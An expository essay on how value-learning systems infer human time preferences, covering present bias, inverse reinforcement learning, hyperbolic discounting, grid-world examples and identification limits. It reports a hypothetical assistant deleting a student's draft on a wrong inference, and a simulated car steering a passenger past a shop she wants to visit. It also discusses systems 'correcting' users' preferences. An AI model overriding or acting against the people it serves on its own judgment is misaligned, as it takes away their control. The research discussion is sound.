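# Inferring human time preferences in value learning, and whether to correct present bias

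## What is present bias, and why does it matter to a system that learns values?

Present bias is the extra weight a person puts on what happens right now, beyond any steady preference for having good things sooner. A person with present bias might set an alarm for six to run before work, then prefer to sleep when it rings. Economists study this as a problem of self-control. It has also become a problem for artificial intelligence, because many AI systems infer what people want from their choices, and a present-biased person regularly makes choices that go against her own plans.

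*Adult Smoking Cessation* (VanFrank, Malarcher and colleagues) reports that of the 28.8 million American adults who smoked in 2022, 67.7% wanted to quit and 53.3% had tried within the past year, but only 8.8% had succeeded. These figures are self-reported, and nicotine addiction explains some of the gap, so present bias can't account for all of it. If a program has data only on the purchases and smoke breaks of a daily smoker who wants to quit, its data will show her choosing cigarettes over abstinence thousands of times a year. Those choices could mean that she values smoking above her health, or that she values her health but keeps failing to act on it. Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2016) raise this case in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* and point out that a model could predict her behaviour well and still fail to identify what she values.

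### Learning values from behaviour

Value learning means having an AI system learn what people value instead of writing it down by hand. Writing it down is hard even for small jobs. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026), a survey of the field and an older, related field in econometrics, repeats the example of a robot scrambling an egg. No one has a formula for how good each possible movement of the robot's arm would be. Such a formula is called a reward function, and it states numerically how good each outcome or action is for the person concerned.

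Ordinary reinforcement learning starts from a reward function and finds the behaviour that maximises it. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) starts from observed behaviour and infers a reward function that explains it. An IRL program usually starts with a candidate reward function, computes how someone with those rewards would act, and adjusts the candidate until the computed behaviour matches the observed behaviour as closely as possible.

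This can work on a very large scale. In the largest published application that Rawat and Rust know of, researchers fitted a model with 360 million parameters to 110 million Google Maps trips, then used it to recommend routes, and route quality improved by 16 to 24%. A mistake about a driver's patience does little damage, though, because she feels the effects of a bad route within the hour. The same mistake matters more for a smoker, because the harm from cigarettes arrives decades later.

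To compute how someone with given rewards would act, the program needs a behavioural model, meaning an assumed rule by which a person's rewards, beliefs and biases produce actions. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (Skalse and Abate, 2025) defines this model as a function that takes a reward function and returns a policy (a way of acting in every situation). IRL inverts that function to infer rewards from behaviour. If the assumed function is wrong, IRL can infer the wrong rewards, however much data there is.

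The standard choice is the softmax rule, which economists know as the multinomial logit and which machine-learning researchers also call Boltzmann rationality:

P(a) = exp(α · EU(a)) / Σ exp(α · EU(a′))

Here P(a) is the probability that the person takes action a, EU(a) is the expected value to her of that action and what follows from it, and the sum runs over every action available to her. α is her choice precision. At α = 0 she picks at random, and as α grows without limit, her probability of picking the best option approaches 1. In between, she makes mistakes, but the more expected value a mistake loses, the less often she makes it.

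Econometrics and inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) explain the randomness in a person's choices differently. In econometric models, as Rawat and Rust explain, the person chooses perfectly given passing tastes that the observer cannot see. In IRL, the model adds a direct preference for mixing one's actions. Both approaches treat departures from the option with the highest expected utility as random, with no consistent direction.

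Suppose the smoker lights up on 19 of every 20 occasions when she could. Under the rule, odds of 19 to 1 mean that α times the difference in value equals the natural logarithm of 19, about 2.9. With α set to 1, the rule therefore implies that a cigarette is worth 2.9 units more to her than going without. This figure rises if she smokes more often. The calculation leaves out her wish to quit, which may also be evidence of what she values.

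Researchers know that humans don't act near-optimally, and some have begun to relax that assumption. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi et al., 2026) models people who are still finding out what they like, such as a film viewer who samples several genres before settling on thrillers. Its intended applications are recommender systems and personal AI assistants. But the smoker's errors may not fade with experience as the viewer's do. The model also leaves out time preferences, because it gives a reward the same weight whenever it arrives.

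### Discount functions and preference reversals

Most models weight rewards by when they arrive. The expected utility of an action, EU(a), adds up rewards that come at different times, and a discount function sets the weight of an outcome at each delay t.

Exponential discounting gives an outcome t periods away the weight δ^t, where δ is between 0 and 1. Rawat and Rust treat it as the common framework for IRL and its econometric counterpart. Paul Samuelson made it central to economics in 1937. According to *Time Discounting and Time Preference* (Frederick, Loewenstein and O'Donoghue, 2002), Samuelson thought it "completely arbitrary" to assume that people behave this way, and rejected any link between his formula and welfare. The formula spread anyway, largely because it was simple and resembled compound interest.

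Hyperbolic discounting gives an outcome at time t the weight 1/(1+kt), which falls steeply at first and slowly later; the constant k sets how steeply. Skalse and Abate point to extensive behavioural research in which this curve fits people and other animals better than the exponential does. Quasi-hyperbolic discounting produces a similar shape with two parameters, β and δ. An outcome now has weight 1, and an outcome at any later time t has weight βδ^t. If β is 1, this is exponential discounting, but if β is below 1, every future outcome is reduced once more by the same factor, and this extra reduction is present bias. Removing it leaves δ, the long-run discount factor.

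(The letter β causes a good deal of confusion in this literature. Rawat and Rust use it for the ordinary discount factor, and Skalse and Abate for choice precision. In the economics of self-control it stands for present bias, and that is the meaning to keep in mind.)

Evans and colleagues give the classic example. A person takes $100 now over $110 tomorrow, yet would rather have $110 in 31 days than $100 in 30 days. When the thirtieth day comes, she takes the $100, although nothing has changed except that time has passed. This is called a preference reversal, because she prefers the later, larger reward in advance but the sooner, smaller one when it becomes available. The table treats dollars as if they were welfare, measures delay in days, and uses parameter values chosen only to make the arithmetic easy to follow.

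| Discount function | $100 now against $110 tomorrow | $100 in 30 days against $110 in 31 |
|---|---|---|
| Exponential, δ = 0.95 | 100 against 104.5: waits | 21.5 against 22.4: waits |
| Hyperbolic, k = 1 | 100 against 55: takes $100 | 3.23 against 3.44: waits |
| Quasi-hyperbolic, β = 0.7, δ = 0.99 | 100 against 76.2: takes $100 | 51.8 against 56.4: waits |

For the exponential discounter, one more day of waiting multiplies the weight by δ, whether that day is tomorrow or a month off. She waits for the extra $10 only if δ is above 100/110, about 0.91, whatever the date. For the hyperbolic discounter, the extra day halves the weight if it starts now and reduces it by about 3% if it starts in a month. Her preference flips when the $100 is nine days away. For the quasi-hyperbolic discounter, β multiplies both sums when both lie in the future, so it cancels out. It affects her choice only when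 one of the two sums is immediate.

It is unrealistic for a person to value $100 next month at only $3.23 today, but the reversal doesn't require so steep a curve. With these two sums, any k above 0.1 per day produces one. Exponential discounting is the only form that rules out such reversals, in which the ranking of two plans changes merely because the date has moved closer. Skalse and Abate trace this result to the economist Robert Strotz in 1955.

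### The gym membership

A choice between two sums of money doesn't show what a person does about her own inconsistency. Skalse and Abate illustrate this question with a small example. Someone can buy a gym membership or go home. If she buys it, she can then exercise or go home, and if she exercises, she enjoys the benefits one step later. Buying has a reward of −1, exercising −16, enjoying the benefits 30, and going home 0. She discounts hyperbolically with k = 1, so she gives rewards a weight of 1 now, 1/2 one step later and 1/3 two steps later.

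At the start, the full plan is worth −1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = −1 − 8 + 10 = 1. Going home is worth 0, so the plan looks good. Once she has paid for the membership, the pain and benefit of exercising are each one step nearer. Exercising is now worth −16 + 30/2 = −1, while going home is still worth 0. The weight on the pain has doubled, from 1/2 to 1, but the weight on the benefit has risen only from 1/3 to 1/2.

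What happens next depends on how she plans. A naive agent doesn't foresee the reversal, so she buys the membership expecting to exercise, then goes home having lost 1. A sophisticated agent foresees the reversal and knows she would never use the membership, so she goes home at once. A resolute agent sticks to her first plan, so she buys the membership and exercises, although by then she would rather not. All three have the same reward and discount functions. Standard IRL assumes exponential discounting, under which the three ways of planning lead to the same behavior, so it has not needed to specify which one the agent uses.

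Foresight saves the sophisticated agent the fee but doesn't get her to exercise, so judged from the starting point she ends at 0 when 1 was available. She would do better with a commitment device, which a person adopts to restrict her own later choices. If the gym fined members 2 for going home, exercising at −1 would beat going home at −2. The full plan would still be worth 1 at the start, so she would gladly sign up for the fine, though a naive agent would see no point in it.

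Foreseeing one's own present bias can sometimes make its effects worse. *Doing It Now or Later* (Rabin and O'Donoghue, 1999) analyses people who must do a task exactly once and choose when. If the effort is immediate and the reward comes later, naive people put the task off, and sophisticated people, who foresee their bias, delay less. But if the reward is immediate, naive people do the task too soon, and sophisticated people do it even sooner. For example, someone saving a good bottle of wine for an anniversary has less reason to hold out tonight if she knows she will open it early anyway.

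A program that assumes exponential discounting has trouble explaining the naive gym-goer, who buys the membership and then goes home. Given her true rewards and no noise, an exponential discounter would either carry the plan through or never start it, whatever the value of δ, because buying the membership and going home loses 1 and gains nothing. The program can treat the wasted fee as noise, or it can change the rewards, for instance by making a membership pleasant to own. The sophisticated agent poses a different problem, because she behaves just like someone with no interest in exercise. Evans and colleagues responded by including naive and sophisticated planning among their program's possible explanations of behaviour.

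### Three things that "impatience" runs together

Suppose a program did manage to recover the discount function along with the rewards. Somebody would still have to decide what to do with it. *Designing Fiduciary Artificial Intelligence* (2023), which deals with AI systems that owe a duty to the person they serve, makes the point that time inconsistency frustrates attempts to learn a person's "true" objective, and floats the idea that an adviser might properly correct it. Whether that is a good idea depends on what the adviser would be correcting. "Impatience" is a loose word for present bias, for steady discounting of one's own future, and for giving little weight to other people who will live later. A formula keeps them apart:

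u₀ + β(δu₁ + δ²u₂ + …) + wV

The u terms are the person's own welfare now and at later dates. V is the welfare of people who live after her, and w is the weight she gives V. A low β, δ or w can each lead her to spend today instead of saving, and a program that fits a single discount rate to her spending will combine their effects into that one rate.

In 1834, before these formulas existed, the Scottish economist John Rae, whose work Frederick and colleagues describe, explained saving by several distinct motives. He treated the wish to leave something to others as separate from prudence and self-restraint in one's own affairs. He also thought sailors and soldiers spent freely because they might not live to enjoy their savings. That is a response to risk, whereas pure time preference means discounting welfare only because it comes later. An observer has to account for the risk before attributing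 any pure time preference to the sailor. Samuelson's model later combined all of these motives into a single discount rate.

The case for correction may differ for each of the three. When β is low, the person disagrees with herself. A smoker who plans on Sunday to stop on Monday, then smokes on Monday, has judged the same cigarette differently on the two days. A system that follows her Sunday judgment is at least arguably acting on her own preferences.

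A person with β = 1 and a low δ discounts the future heavily but consistently. At twenty she gives her sixties little weight, and she never breaks a plan, so anyone who wants to correct her needs an argument that doesn't rest on her own changes of mind. In *Risky Behavior among Youths*, O'Donoghue and Rabin (2001) treat this steady myopia separately from the pull of immediate gratification, and they offer such an argument. An adolescent may care very little about herself at thirty-five, but it doesn't follow that the rest of us should care just as little about her at that age. They conclude that an outsider judging her welfare should not discount at all. The argument is easier to accept for a fifteen-year-old than for an adult who has thought the matter over.

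Giving little weight to later people is a separate issue, because it need not involve impatience of any kind. Someone can exercise on schedule, save carefully for her old age, and make no provision for anyone born after her death. Her β and δ may both be close to 1. She may have a considered view about what she owes to descendants, or she may never have faced a choice that would reveal one. Better self-control would not change her behaviour, which disadvantages people who have no say in it.

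## How can a program infer the values of someone who is inconsistent over time?

A program can allow for a person's inconsistency by estimating it together with her rewards. This approach goes back to Evans and colleagues, who modeled how a naive or a sophisticated person would act for any given set of rewards. They then had a program infer from a few observed actions what kinds of people might have taken them. Later papers reuse their small grid world and these two kinds of inconsistent planner.

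### The behavioural model

The person in their model picks actions by the softmax rule, with choice precision α. For someone who doesn't discount, the expected utility of an action is the utility of the action itself plus the expected utility of whatever she does next (utility here means the same as reward):

EU(s, a) = U(s, a) + E[EU(s′, a′)]

Here s is her present situation, a is the action, s′ is the situation it leads to, and a′ is her next action. E averages over the possibilities. To evaluate a first step, she has to predict her own later choices.

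To represent impatience, Evans and colleagues add a counter, d, for the number of steps between now and an outcome, and give the outcome a weight of 1/(1+kd):

EU(s, a, d) = U(s, a)/(1 + kd) + E[EU(s′, a′, d + 1)]

When she acts, the counter is at 0. The naive person predicts her next action as if the counter will be at d + 1, so she assumes she will keep weighing everything as she does today. The sophisticated person predicts it with the counter at 0, its actual value at that time. The two planners are otherwise identical.

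The model also allows for false beliefs. A person can think it likely that a shop is open when it is closed, and she revises that belief by Bayes' rule when she sees the door. Five things therefore describe a person: her utilities U, her initial beliefs, her type Y (no discounting, naive or sophisticated), her k and her α. The program applies Bayes' rule to all five at once:

P(U, beliefs, Y, k, α | actions) ∝ P(actions | U, beliefs, Y, k, α) × P(U, beliefs, Y, k, α)

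The first factor on the right is the probability that such a person would take the observed actions, calculated with the softmax rule. The second is the prior, which is how plausible such a person was before any actions were observed. Evans and colleagues gave each of the five parameters a uniform prior over a limited range, divided the continuous ones into a grid, and computed the result for every combination. This is feasible only because the problems are tiny. The output is a joint posterior, which assigns a probability to each complete description of a person, so it can show that one value of U is plausible only with a certain k.

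### The donut shop and the vegetarian cafe

The grid represents a small neighbourhood with a vegetarian cafe, a noodle shop and two branches of a donut shop. Alice sets off for the cafe by the shortest route, which takes her past the second donut branch, and she stops and eats there. If she had wanted donuts all along, she could have gone to the first branch, which was nearer. Beth has similar preferences but takes a longer route that avoids the donuts and reaches the cafe.

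One set of utilities can produce both walks. Suppose, for example, that k is 1, a donut lunch is worth 12 and a cafe lunch is worth 23. The first donut branch is 5 steps from the start and the second is 6. The cafe is 8 steps away by the short route and 10 by the long one.

| Seen from | Nearer donut branch | Donut branch on the route | Cafe, short route | Cafe, long route |
|---|---|---|---|---|
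| The start | 12/6 = 2 | 12/7 = 1.71 | 23/9 = 2.56 | 23/11 = 2.09 |
| Five steps along the short route | – | 12/2 = 6 | 23/4 = 5.75 | – |

Alice is naive, so she picks the short route, which she values at 2.56. Five steps later the donuts are one step away, and she prefers them, at 6, to continuing, at 5.75. Beth is sophisticated and knows that the short route would end in donuts, which are worth only 1.71 to her at the start. She takes the long route, worth 2.09, over the nearer donut branch, worth 2.

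These walks narrow the value of the cafe to a small range. If k is 1 and neither woman makes random errors, the cafe must be worth between 18 and 24 to Alice. If it were worth less than 18, she would have gone straight to the nearer donuts, and if it were worth more than 24, she would have walked past the second branch. For Beth, the cafe must be worth between 22 and 24.

Evans and colleagues' program reached the same kind of conclusion with a slightly richer set-up, in which each restaurant has one utility on arrival and another a step later, so a donut can be pleasant at once and regrettable afterwards. The program inferred from Alice's walk that either her choices were very noisy or she was naive. If she was naive, the cafe had to be worth more to her than the donuts, but not much more.

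Beth's walk is more ambiguous if the program doesn't assume that she knows the neighbourhood. Suppose the noodle shop is closed. Beth might have been heading there, found it shut and settled for the cafe. The program allows for this explanation, but gives the noodle shop a high utility only in hypotheses where Beth strongly believed it was open.

In a third example, the program observed one person's lunches on three occasions. She ate donuts twice and went to the cafe once, by Beth's long route. The program still gave a probability of 0.59 (±0.05) that she prefers the cafe, because of the route she took. Someone who prefers donuts has no reason to walk round them, so the third lunch would have to be a large random error, whereas someone who prefers the cafe but gives in to temptation could plausibly make all three choices. When Evans and colleagues gave very noisy choosers a lower prior probability,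 the probability that she prefers the cafe rose. A model without time inconsistency inferred that she prefers donuts and could explain the long route only as noise.

A probability of 0.59 is odds of about 1.4 to 1, so the conclusion from these three lunches is weak and depends on the prior's assumptions about noise. But the example shows that a program can infer that a person values one option most even when she chooses another most often.

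### Human judges as the standard

Evans and colleagues made up their lunch scenarios, so they had no true preferences to check their program's inferences against. They instead compared its inferences with those of human judges, assuming that people are good at inferring each other's preferences in simple, familiar settings.

In the first experiment, 120 people saw either Alice's walk or Beth's. They had also seen two earlier walks that suggested a preference for the cafe, and they knew that the walker had accurate information. They rated four explanations from 1 to 3. Those who saw Alice's walk rated giving in to temptation highest, and those who saw Beth's rated avoiding temptation highest, ahead of explanations such as wanting variety or a long walk.

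The second experiment gave people no earlier walks to go on and no assurance that the walker knew which shops were open. Thirty-one people explained Alice's walk in their own words, and 40 explained Beth's. They now gave explanations based on false beliefs ("He did not know there was a closer location") or plain preference, such as liking the second donut shop more, more often than explanations based on inconsistency. The program ranked the explanations the same way. Even a naive walker takes Alice's route only if her utilities fall in a narrow range, which makes the walk fairly unlikely under that hypothesis, while a false belief fits the walk under many more settings.

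This second result is probably more relevant to real systems. A program that has only a log of purchases is closer to the second group of judges than to the first. It will often rate temptation as a possible explanation but not the most probable one.

In the third experiment, 50 people saw the three lunches, and 54% inferred a preference for the cafe. Evans and colleagues compare this with their program's 59% and report a 95% margin of 7 points. But 7 points is about one standard error for a sample of 50, so the 95% margin should be nearer 14, and the result is not clearly different from an even split. It does count against the idea that people assume the most frequent choice is the most valued, since almost everyone would then have inferred a preference for the donuts. However, guessing would also have produced an even split.

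Human judges are also an awkward standard in principle, because a program that agrees with them has reproduced the way people explain one another's behavior, including any tendency to mistake a taste for donuts for weakness of will. Evans and colleagues list finding another standard among their priorities for further work.

### Learning the bias instead of assuming it

A program of this kind can only find biases that its designers thought of. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) describes a graduate student who starts a paper a month early, expecting it to take two weeks, and still misses the deadline because she underestimated the work. A program that knows only about hyperbolic discounting might conclude that she enjoys long nights of writing, and an assistant acting on that conclusion might delete her draft so that she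 could write it again.

Their alternative is to learn the whole planning procedure from data. A neural network takes in a map and a reward function and predicts the actions a person would take. The program first trains the network to match observed behaviour, then holds it fixed and adjusts the rewards until the predicted actions match the person's actions on new maps. It can't learn both planning and rewards from behaviour alone, because an unrestricted planning procedure can make any rewards fit any behaviour. Shah and colleagues therefore tried two extra assumptions. In one version, they gave the program the true rewards for 7,000 of its 8,000 demonstrations. In the other, they gave it none, but first trained the network to imitate an optimal planner. Without this initial training, the inferred rewards were almost useless.

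They tested this on simulated people in 14-by-14 mazes in which seven squares carried a reward or a penalty. An optimal planner then acted on the inferred rewards, and its score was the true reward it collected, as a percentage of the maximum. The table gives the scores for hyperbolic discounters, with and without random noise in their choices. The three middle columns use the neural network, and the last uses an exact planning calculation.

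| Simulated person | Assumed optimal | Assumed softmax | Bias learned from known rewards | Exact planner, no time inconsistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | 86.4 | 74.4 | 91.1 | 96.1 |
| Sophisticated | 87.5 | 77.1 | 91.8 | 96.7 |
| Naive, noisy | 52.8 | 77.3 | 98.5 | 47.7 |
| Sophisticated, noisy | 51.5 | 74.5 | 98.8 | 48.0 |

Among the neural networks, those that learned the bias beat those that used either fixed assumption, by more than 20 points for the noisy discounters. But the network was an imprecise planner. When the simulated person was perfectly rational, it scored about 87%, compared with 98.1% for the exact calculation. For noiseless discounters, an exact planner that ignored time inconsistency did better than a network that had learned it. Shah and colleagues conclude that, for the foreseeable future, systems will need something between learning everything and assuming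 a known bias.

The high scores in the first two rows may reflect the mazes more than time inconsistency. Shah and colleagues suspect that if a person eventually reaches the best square, a program that assumes she is optimal can identify that square and go there. The behavior of a smoker who never manages to quit gives no such evidence of her goal. The method also assumes that a person plans the same way across similar tasks, which they call a strong assumption because people may well have different biases in different parts of life.

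### How a known bias can help

Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, found that a program can often learn more about what someone values when she is irrational than when she is perfectly rational. They started from the Bellman equation, a standard rule that values a situation as the highest available sum of the reward now and the discounted value of what follows. They changed one part of it at a time to simulate short-sighted, over-optimistic, loss-averse and noisy people, among others. Then they measured how much an ideal program that knew each person's exact bias could learn about her rewards from her behaviour. In small random problems, every bias except one modelled on loss aversion had at least one setting that made the person more informative than a rational one.

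A driver who plans only a few steps ahead can reveal more about her values than one who plans further ahead. In one simulation, a driver has to merge into traffic, and she has one of four reward functions that differ in how much she likes speed. A program that considers all four equally likely starts with an uncertainty of ln 4, or about 1.386. Watching a driver who plans seven steps ahead reduces this only to 1.383, because such drivers all merge between the same two cars, however much they like speed. Watching one who plans three steps ahead reduces it to 0.690, because a short-sighted driver who loves speed leaves the road to overtake, while the others still merge.

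The donut example works the same way. A person who doesn't discount or make errors goes to the cafe whenever it is worth more than 12 to her, so her choice shows only that its value is above 12. The program can infer from Beth's detour that the cafe is worth between 22 and 24 to her, but only if it already knows that she is sophisticated and that her k is 1.

Even random errors can help a program infer someone's values. A perfectly rational person always picks the better of two options, however small the difference. Someone who follows the softmax rule picks the worse option less often when the difference is larger, so if α is known, the program can work out the difference from how often she errs. Chan and colleagues prove that in some problems a program can learn everything about the rewards from softmax behaviour but nothing from rational behaviour.

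The benefit depends on having the right model. When the simulated person had one of the other biases and the program assumed softmax, its conclusions were often worse than the prior it held before watching her. In one grid, a short-sighted person walks to a nearby reward because a larger one lies beyond her planning horizon. A softmax program assumes that she compared the two and infers that the nearby reward is almost as good. By the same reasoning, it would infer that the smoker values cigarettes nearly as much as thirty years of better health.

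The model does not have to be exact, though. In many cases, a program that assumed the right kind of bias but the wrong strength still did much better than one that assumed softmax. This held even when the program confused two kinds of short-sightedness, a limited planning horizon and a low discount factor. That is encouraging for a method that must estimate k from a few choices.

It is less clear how far this applies to preference reversals. The hyperbolic person in these simulations discounts by an amount that depends on the size of the reward she expects. Schultheis, Rothkopf and Koeppl (2022), in *Reinforcement Learning with Non-Exponential Discounting*, point out that time enters such models only indirectly, so a researcher can't use them to recover a particular discount function. These models also can't represent the difference between Alice and Beth. All these results come from simulations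 because, as Chan and colleagues explain, an experimenter testing the method on real people would need to know their true rewards, and could learn those only by making assumptions about their biases.

### Recovering the discount function itself

Schultheis and colleagues reverse the usual problem by taking the reward function as given and inferring the discount function. Their program uses the moments when a person switches from one action to another. Both actions must be equally good to her then, so the program searches for discount parameters that make the two actions' values equal at every observed switch.

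The two tests used simulated people and no human data. In one, a person repeatedly chooses between spending her income for an immediate reward and paying it into an account that earns interest. The parameters that best fit her choices were close to those that had generated them. The other test, in which a person moves along a line between a small reward nearby and a large one further away, gave a similar result.

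They also have a different view of why people discount hyperbolically. Suppose that a promised reward might disappear at any time, and that the risk is constant but unknown. Every day the reward survives is some evidence that the risk is low. If the person's beliefs about the risk follow a gamma distribution (a common choice for an unknown rate) with shape parameter a and rate parameter b, the reward's average chance of surviving to time t is:

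1/(1 + t/b)^a

With a set to 1, this is exactly the hyperbolic weight 1/(1+kt), where k is 1/b.

This person has the same curve as a present-biased one but keeps to her plans. In the earlier choice between $100 and $110 a day later, with k = 1 per day, she too takes the $100 if it is available today but plans to wait for the $110 if the $100 is 30 days off. When day 30 comes, the offer has already lasted a month, so she thinks one more day carries little risk. The weight on tomorrow is now 31/32, which makes the $110 worth about $106.6 to her, and she waits as planned. For the present-biased person in the model of Evans and colleagues, the counter goes back to 0 on day 30, and she takes the $100. The two people give identical answers on the first day, so a program that has only that day's answers can't distinguish them.

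An automated investment adviser might need to infer a client's rewards and discounting together. In *Inference of Utilities and Time Preference in Sequential Decision-Making*, Cao, Wu and Xu (2024) consider an adviser that learns from a client's past decisions. They prove that, under certain conditions, the client's optimal policy for spending and investing determines both her utility functions and her discount weights. Each weight applies to a calendar date and can be higher in a year when her children's college fees are due, so a high weight may reflect need rather than impatience. The theorems assume that the client optimises correctly, which a present-biased client may not do, and the algorithm they test assumes exponential discounting.

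### An assistant that plans around the user

A program that has estimated someone's k can use the estimate to change what she does. Çelikok, Oliehoek and Kaski (2022), in *Best-Response Bayesian Reinforcement Learning with Bayes-adaptive POMDPs for Centaurs*, model a human and an AI system that act as a single decision-maker, which they call a centaur. In their example, Alice has asked a self-driving car to take her to the nearest vegan restaurant, and the direct route passes a donut shop.

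At each step the car proposes a move, and she can accept it or take the wheel. Taking the wheel requires some effort, so she does it only when the value she would lose by accepting, as she sees it at that moment, outweighs that effort. The car's program is given her restaurant preferences, but it has to infer her k and how much the effort of intervening matters to her. It starts with a range of candidates for both and narrows them down each time she intervenes or accepts a move.

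A strongly hyperbolic passenger (k = 7.5) always stopped for donuts when the penalty for intervening was close to zero, and the car could not prevent it. When the penalty was 0.4 or more, the car drove straight past the donut shop. At penalties in between, the car tried the direct route in the first few episodes and she took the wheel. After that, it turned off early onto a detour that was two steps longer, and she did not intervene. A passenger with a low k never disagreed with the car.

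The detour is the same plan that Beth makes for herself, but here the program makes it for someone who wouldn't do so herself. At the turning, the donuts are still far enough away that missing them seems to her a smaller loss than the trouble of taking the wheel. Driving past the donut shop is a different kind of help, since at that moment she wants to stop but lets the program drive on because taking the wheel is too much trouble. Çelikok and colleagues score both as improvements because they measure success by her total undiscounted reward. Like the work on discount functions, this is a simulation, and it takes her underlying preferences as known.

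### Work since 2025

Recent work has made more progress on scaling up inference than on accounting for bias. Rawat and Rust (August 2026) still find relatively little work on how to infer the rewards of people who don't optimise perfectly, or on how to tell whether someone is unable to optimise or has mistaken beliefs. Their examples mostly concern beliefs and attention. Anderson and colleagues (2025) trace mistakes by professional tennis players to distorted beliefs, and Mu and colleagues (2025) do the same for subjects in laboratory experiments. Hoiles, Krishnamurthy and Pattanayak (2020) model people for whom gathering information is costly, and infer both that cost and the people's rewards.

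Skalse and Abate's 2025 paper addresses present bias more directly, but it analyzes what anyone could infer in principle and doesn't provide a tested method for real people.

Researchers are using methods that assume rationality to study behaviour where temptation seems likely. Rawat and Rust describe a model by Lee, Sudhir and Wang (2026) of people who read serialised fiction one paid episode at a time. It infers the readers' rewards from the text of the chapters and from their later purchases, and its results include advice on where a publisher should place paywalls. The model assumes that each reader weighs the cost of the next episode against the expected value of continuing. Such a model would treat someone who reads until three in the morning and regrets it as a person who values the next episode highly.

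### What the method counts as the preference

When Evans and colleagues report that someone prefers the cafe, they mean that its utility is higher before any discounting. They treat U as her preference and k as part of a bias, but the data don't require this division. A program needs both numbers to predict her lunch, and its predictions are the same whatever the numbers are called. The division matters when a system recommends something. A system that drops k recommends the cafe, while one that keeps k recommends donuts if she asks at the door of the donut shop. Treating k as a bias therefore builds in the correction before anyone has argued that her discounting is a mistake.

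The correction also goes further than removing present bias. Suppose the cafe is worth 13 to someone and donuts are still worth 12, and the program has learned this from days when both were next door and she chose the cafe. She then starts from the original point, where the cafe is 8 steps away and the nearer donut shop is 5. Discounting reduces the cafe's value to 13/9, or 1.44, and the donuts' value to 2, so she goes straight to the donuts, as she planned. By the undiscounted measure she has still chosen wrongly, even though no earlier or later self disagrees with her about this walk.

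The long-run criterion is a gentler correction, which sets β to 1 and leaves δ, a person's steady impatience, unchanged. The model of Evans and colleagues can't separate present bias from steady impatience, because its only types are no discounting, naive and sophisticated, and none of these discounts exponentially. The program would have to describe an exponential discounter as hyperbolic or noisy, and correcting her bias would also remove whatever part of her steady impatience it had attributed to k. This hardly matters for a walk to lunch, but over a working life it would mean advising her to give her sixties the same weight as her twenties, whether or not she had shown any sign of wanting to.

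The later papers mostly use the same standard. Chan and colleagues define a person as irrational if her planning ever earns less than the optimal policy would at the environment's discount rate, so anyone who discounts more steeply can count as irrational by definition. Schultheis and colleagues are the exception, because they allow the discount function to reflect a sensible belief about risk. If the person at the donut shop discounts because the cafe often runs out of food, a program that sets her k to zero will ignore that risk and often send her on a long walk to a cafe that has no food.

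## Can choices alone tell impatience from not caring?

A program can infer both someone's values and her impatience only if it sees choices that the two affect differently, and many everyday choices aren't like that. Suppose that a workout costs 12 units of welfare now and brings a benefit one period later, and that δ is 1, so nobody discounts steadily. Carol would gain 20, but her β is 0.5, so the benefit is worth only 10 to her when she has to decide, and she skips the workout. David has no present bias (his β is 1), but he would gain only 10, so he skips it too.

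Carol is impatient, while David doesn't get much out of exercise. Watching them for longer doesn't reveal this difference. Under the softmax rule with α at 1, the log odds of exercising are βb − 12, which is −2 for both, so each exercises on about 12% of days. An observer who knows the cost and α can learn from those days that βb is 10, but not what β or b is. If a Bayesian program initially assigned Carol's description twice the probability of David's, it would still do so after ten years of data, because the two descriptions give every observation the same probability.

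Advance choices do separate Carol from David. One period earlier, the cost and the benefit both lie in the future, so β multiplies both. Carol values a commitment to exercise at 0.5 × (20 − 12) = 4 and signs up. David values it at 10 − 12 = −2 and declines. With noise, Carol would sign up about 98% of the time and David about 12%. The observer can also calculate β, because the log odds in advance minus the log odds on the day equal 12(1 − β). The difference is 6 for Carol and 0 for David, so her β is 0.5 and his is 1.

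An assistant that applies the long-run criterion, setting β to 1, would push Carol to exercise, and she would gain 8. If it mistook David for someone like Carol, it would push him to exercise too, leaving him 2 worse off.

### The nonidentification theorem

This example contains a single repeated choice, but even a long and varied record generally doesn't show whether someone is impatient or doesn't care. John Rust showed this for exponential discounters in 1994, as did Thierry Magnac and David Thesmar in 2002, and *Identifying Present-Biased Discount Functions in Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (Abbring, Daljord and Iskhakov, 2020) extended the result to people with present bias. For any β and δ, some set of utilities reproduces the person's choice probabilities exactly, in every situation and every period. That set is unique once the observer fixes the utility of a reference action, usually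 at zero.

The proof works backwards from the last period, using the fact that softmax choices reveal differences in value. With α at 1, and the reference action's utility at zero:

ln[P(a)/P(reference)] = u(a) + βδ × (difference in expected future value)

In the last period there is no future, so the log odds of an action equal its utility. From these utilities the observer can calculate the value of entering the last period in each possible situation. One period earlier, the observer knows the log odds and the future values and has assumed β and δ, so subtracting the second term on the right from the log odds gives u(a). The same step works for each earlier period, and it always works because u(a) can take any value.

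Suppose a smoker lights up on 19 of 20 occasions, so her log odds of smoking are about 2.9, and an observer believes that each cigarette lowers her future welfare by 10. If she counts that harm in full (βδ = 1), she must enjoy a cigarette 12.9 units more than going without. If βδ is 0.5, the difference is 7.9 units, and if βδ is 0.1, it is 3.9. All three accounts fit her behaviour perfectly, so a perfect fit is no evidence for the discounting that the observer assumed.

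Rawat and Rust compare the number of unknowns with the number of probabilities that choices reveal. With ten situations and two actions, behaviour gives 10 independent probabilities, but the rewards, the discount factor and the person's beliefs about where each action leads contain 211 unknowns. An observer who knows all the beliefs still has 11 unknowns to infer, or 12 with present bias.

They also describe a trivial way to fit any behaviour by setting the reward of each action equal to the logarithm of its probability. For the smoker this gives −0.05 for smoking and −3.0 for abstaining. The person described by these rewards has no reason to think about the future, so the fit is exact whatever her discount factor. But the model can predict wrongly when circumstances change. If a new treatment halved the later harm of smoking, a model with these rewards would predict no change in her habits,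 whereas the smoker with a βδ of 1 would find smoking 5 units more attractive.

### Exclusion restrictions

That failure also suggests how to tell impatience from not caring. If an event changes only the future consequences of an action, the person's response to it shows how much weight she gives the future. This inference relies on what economists call an exclusion restriction, the assumption that an action has the same immediate utility in two situations even though they lead to different futures.

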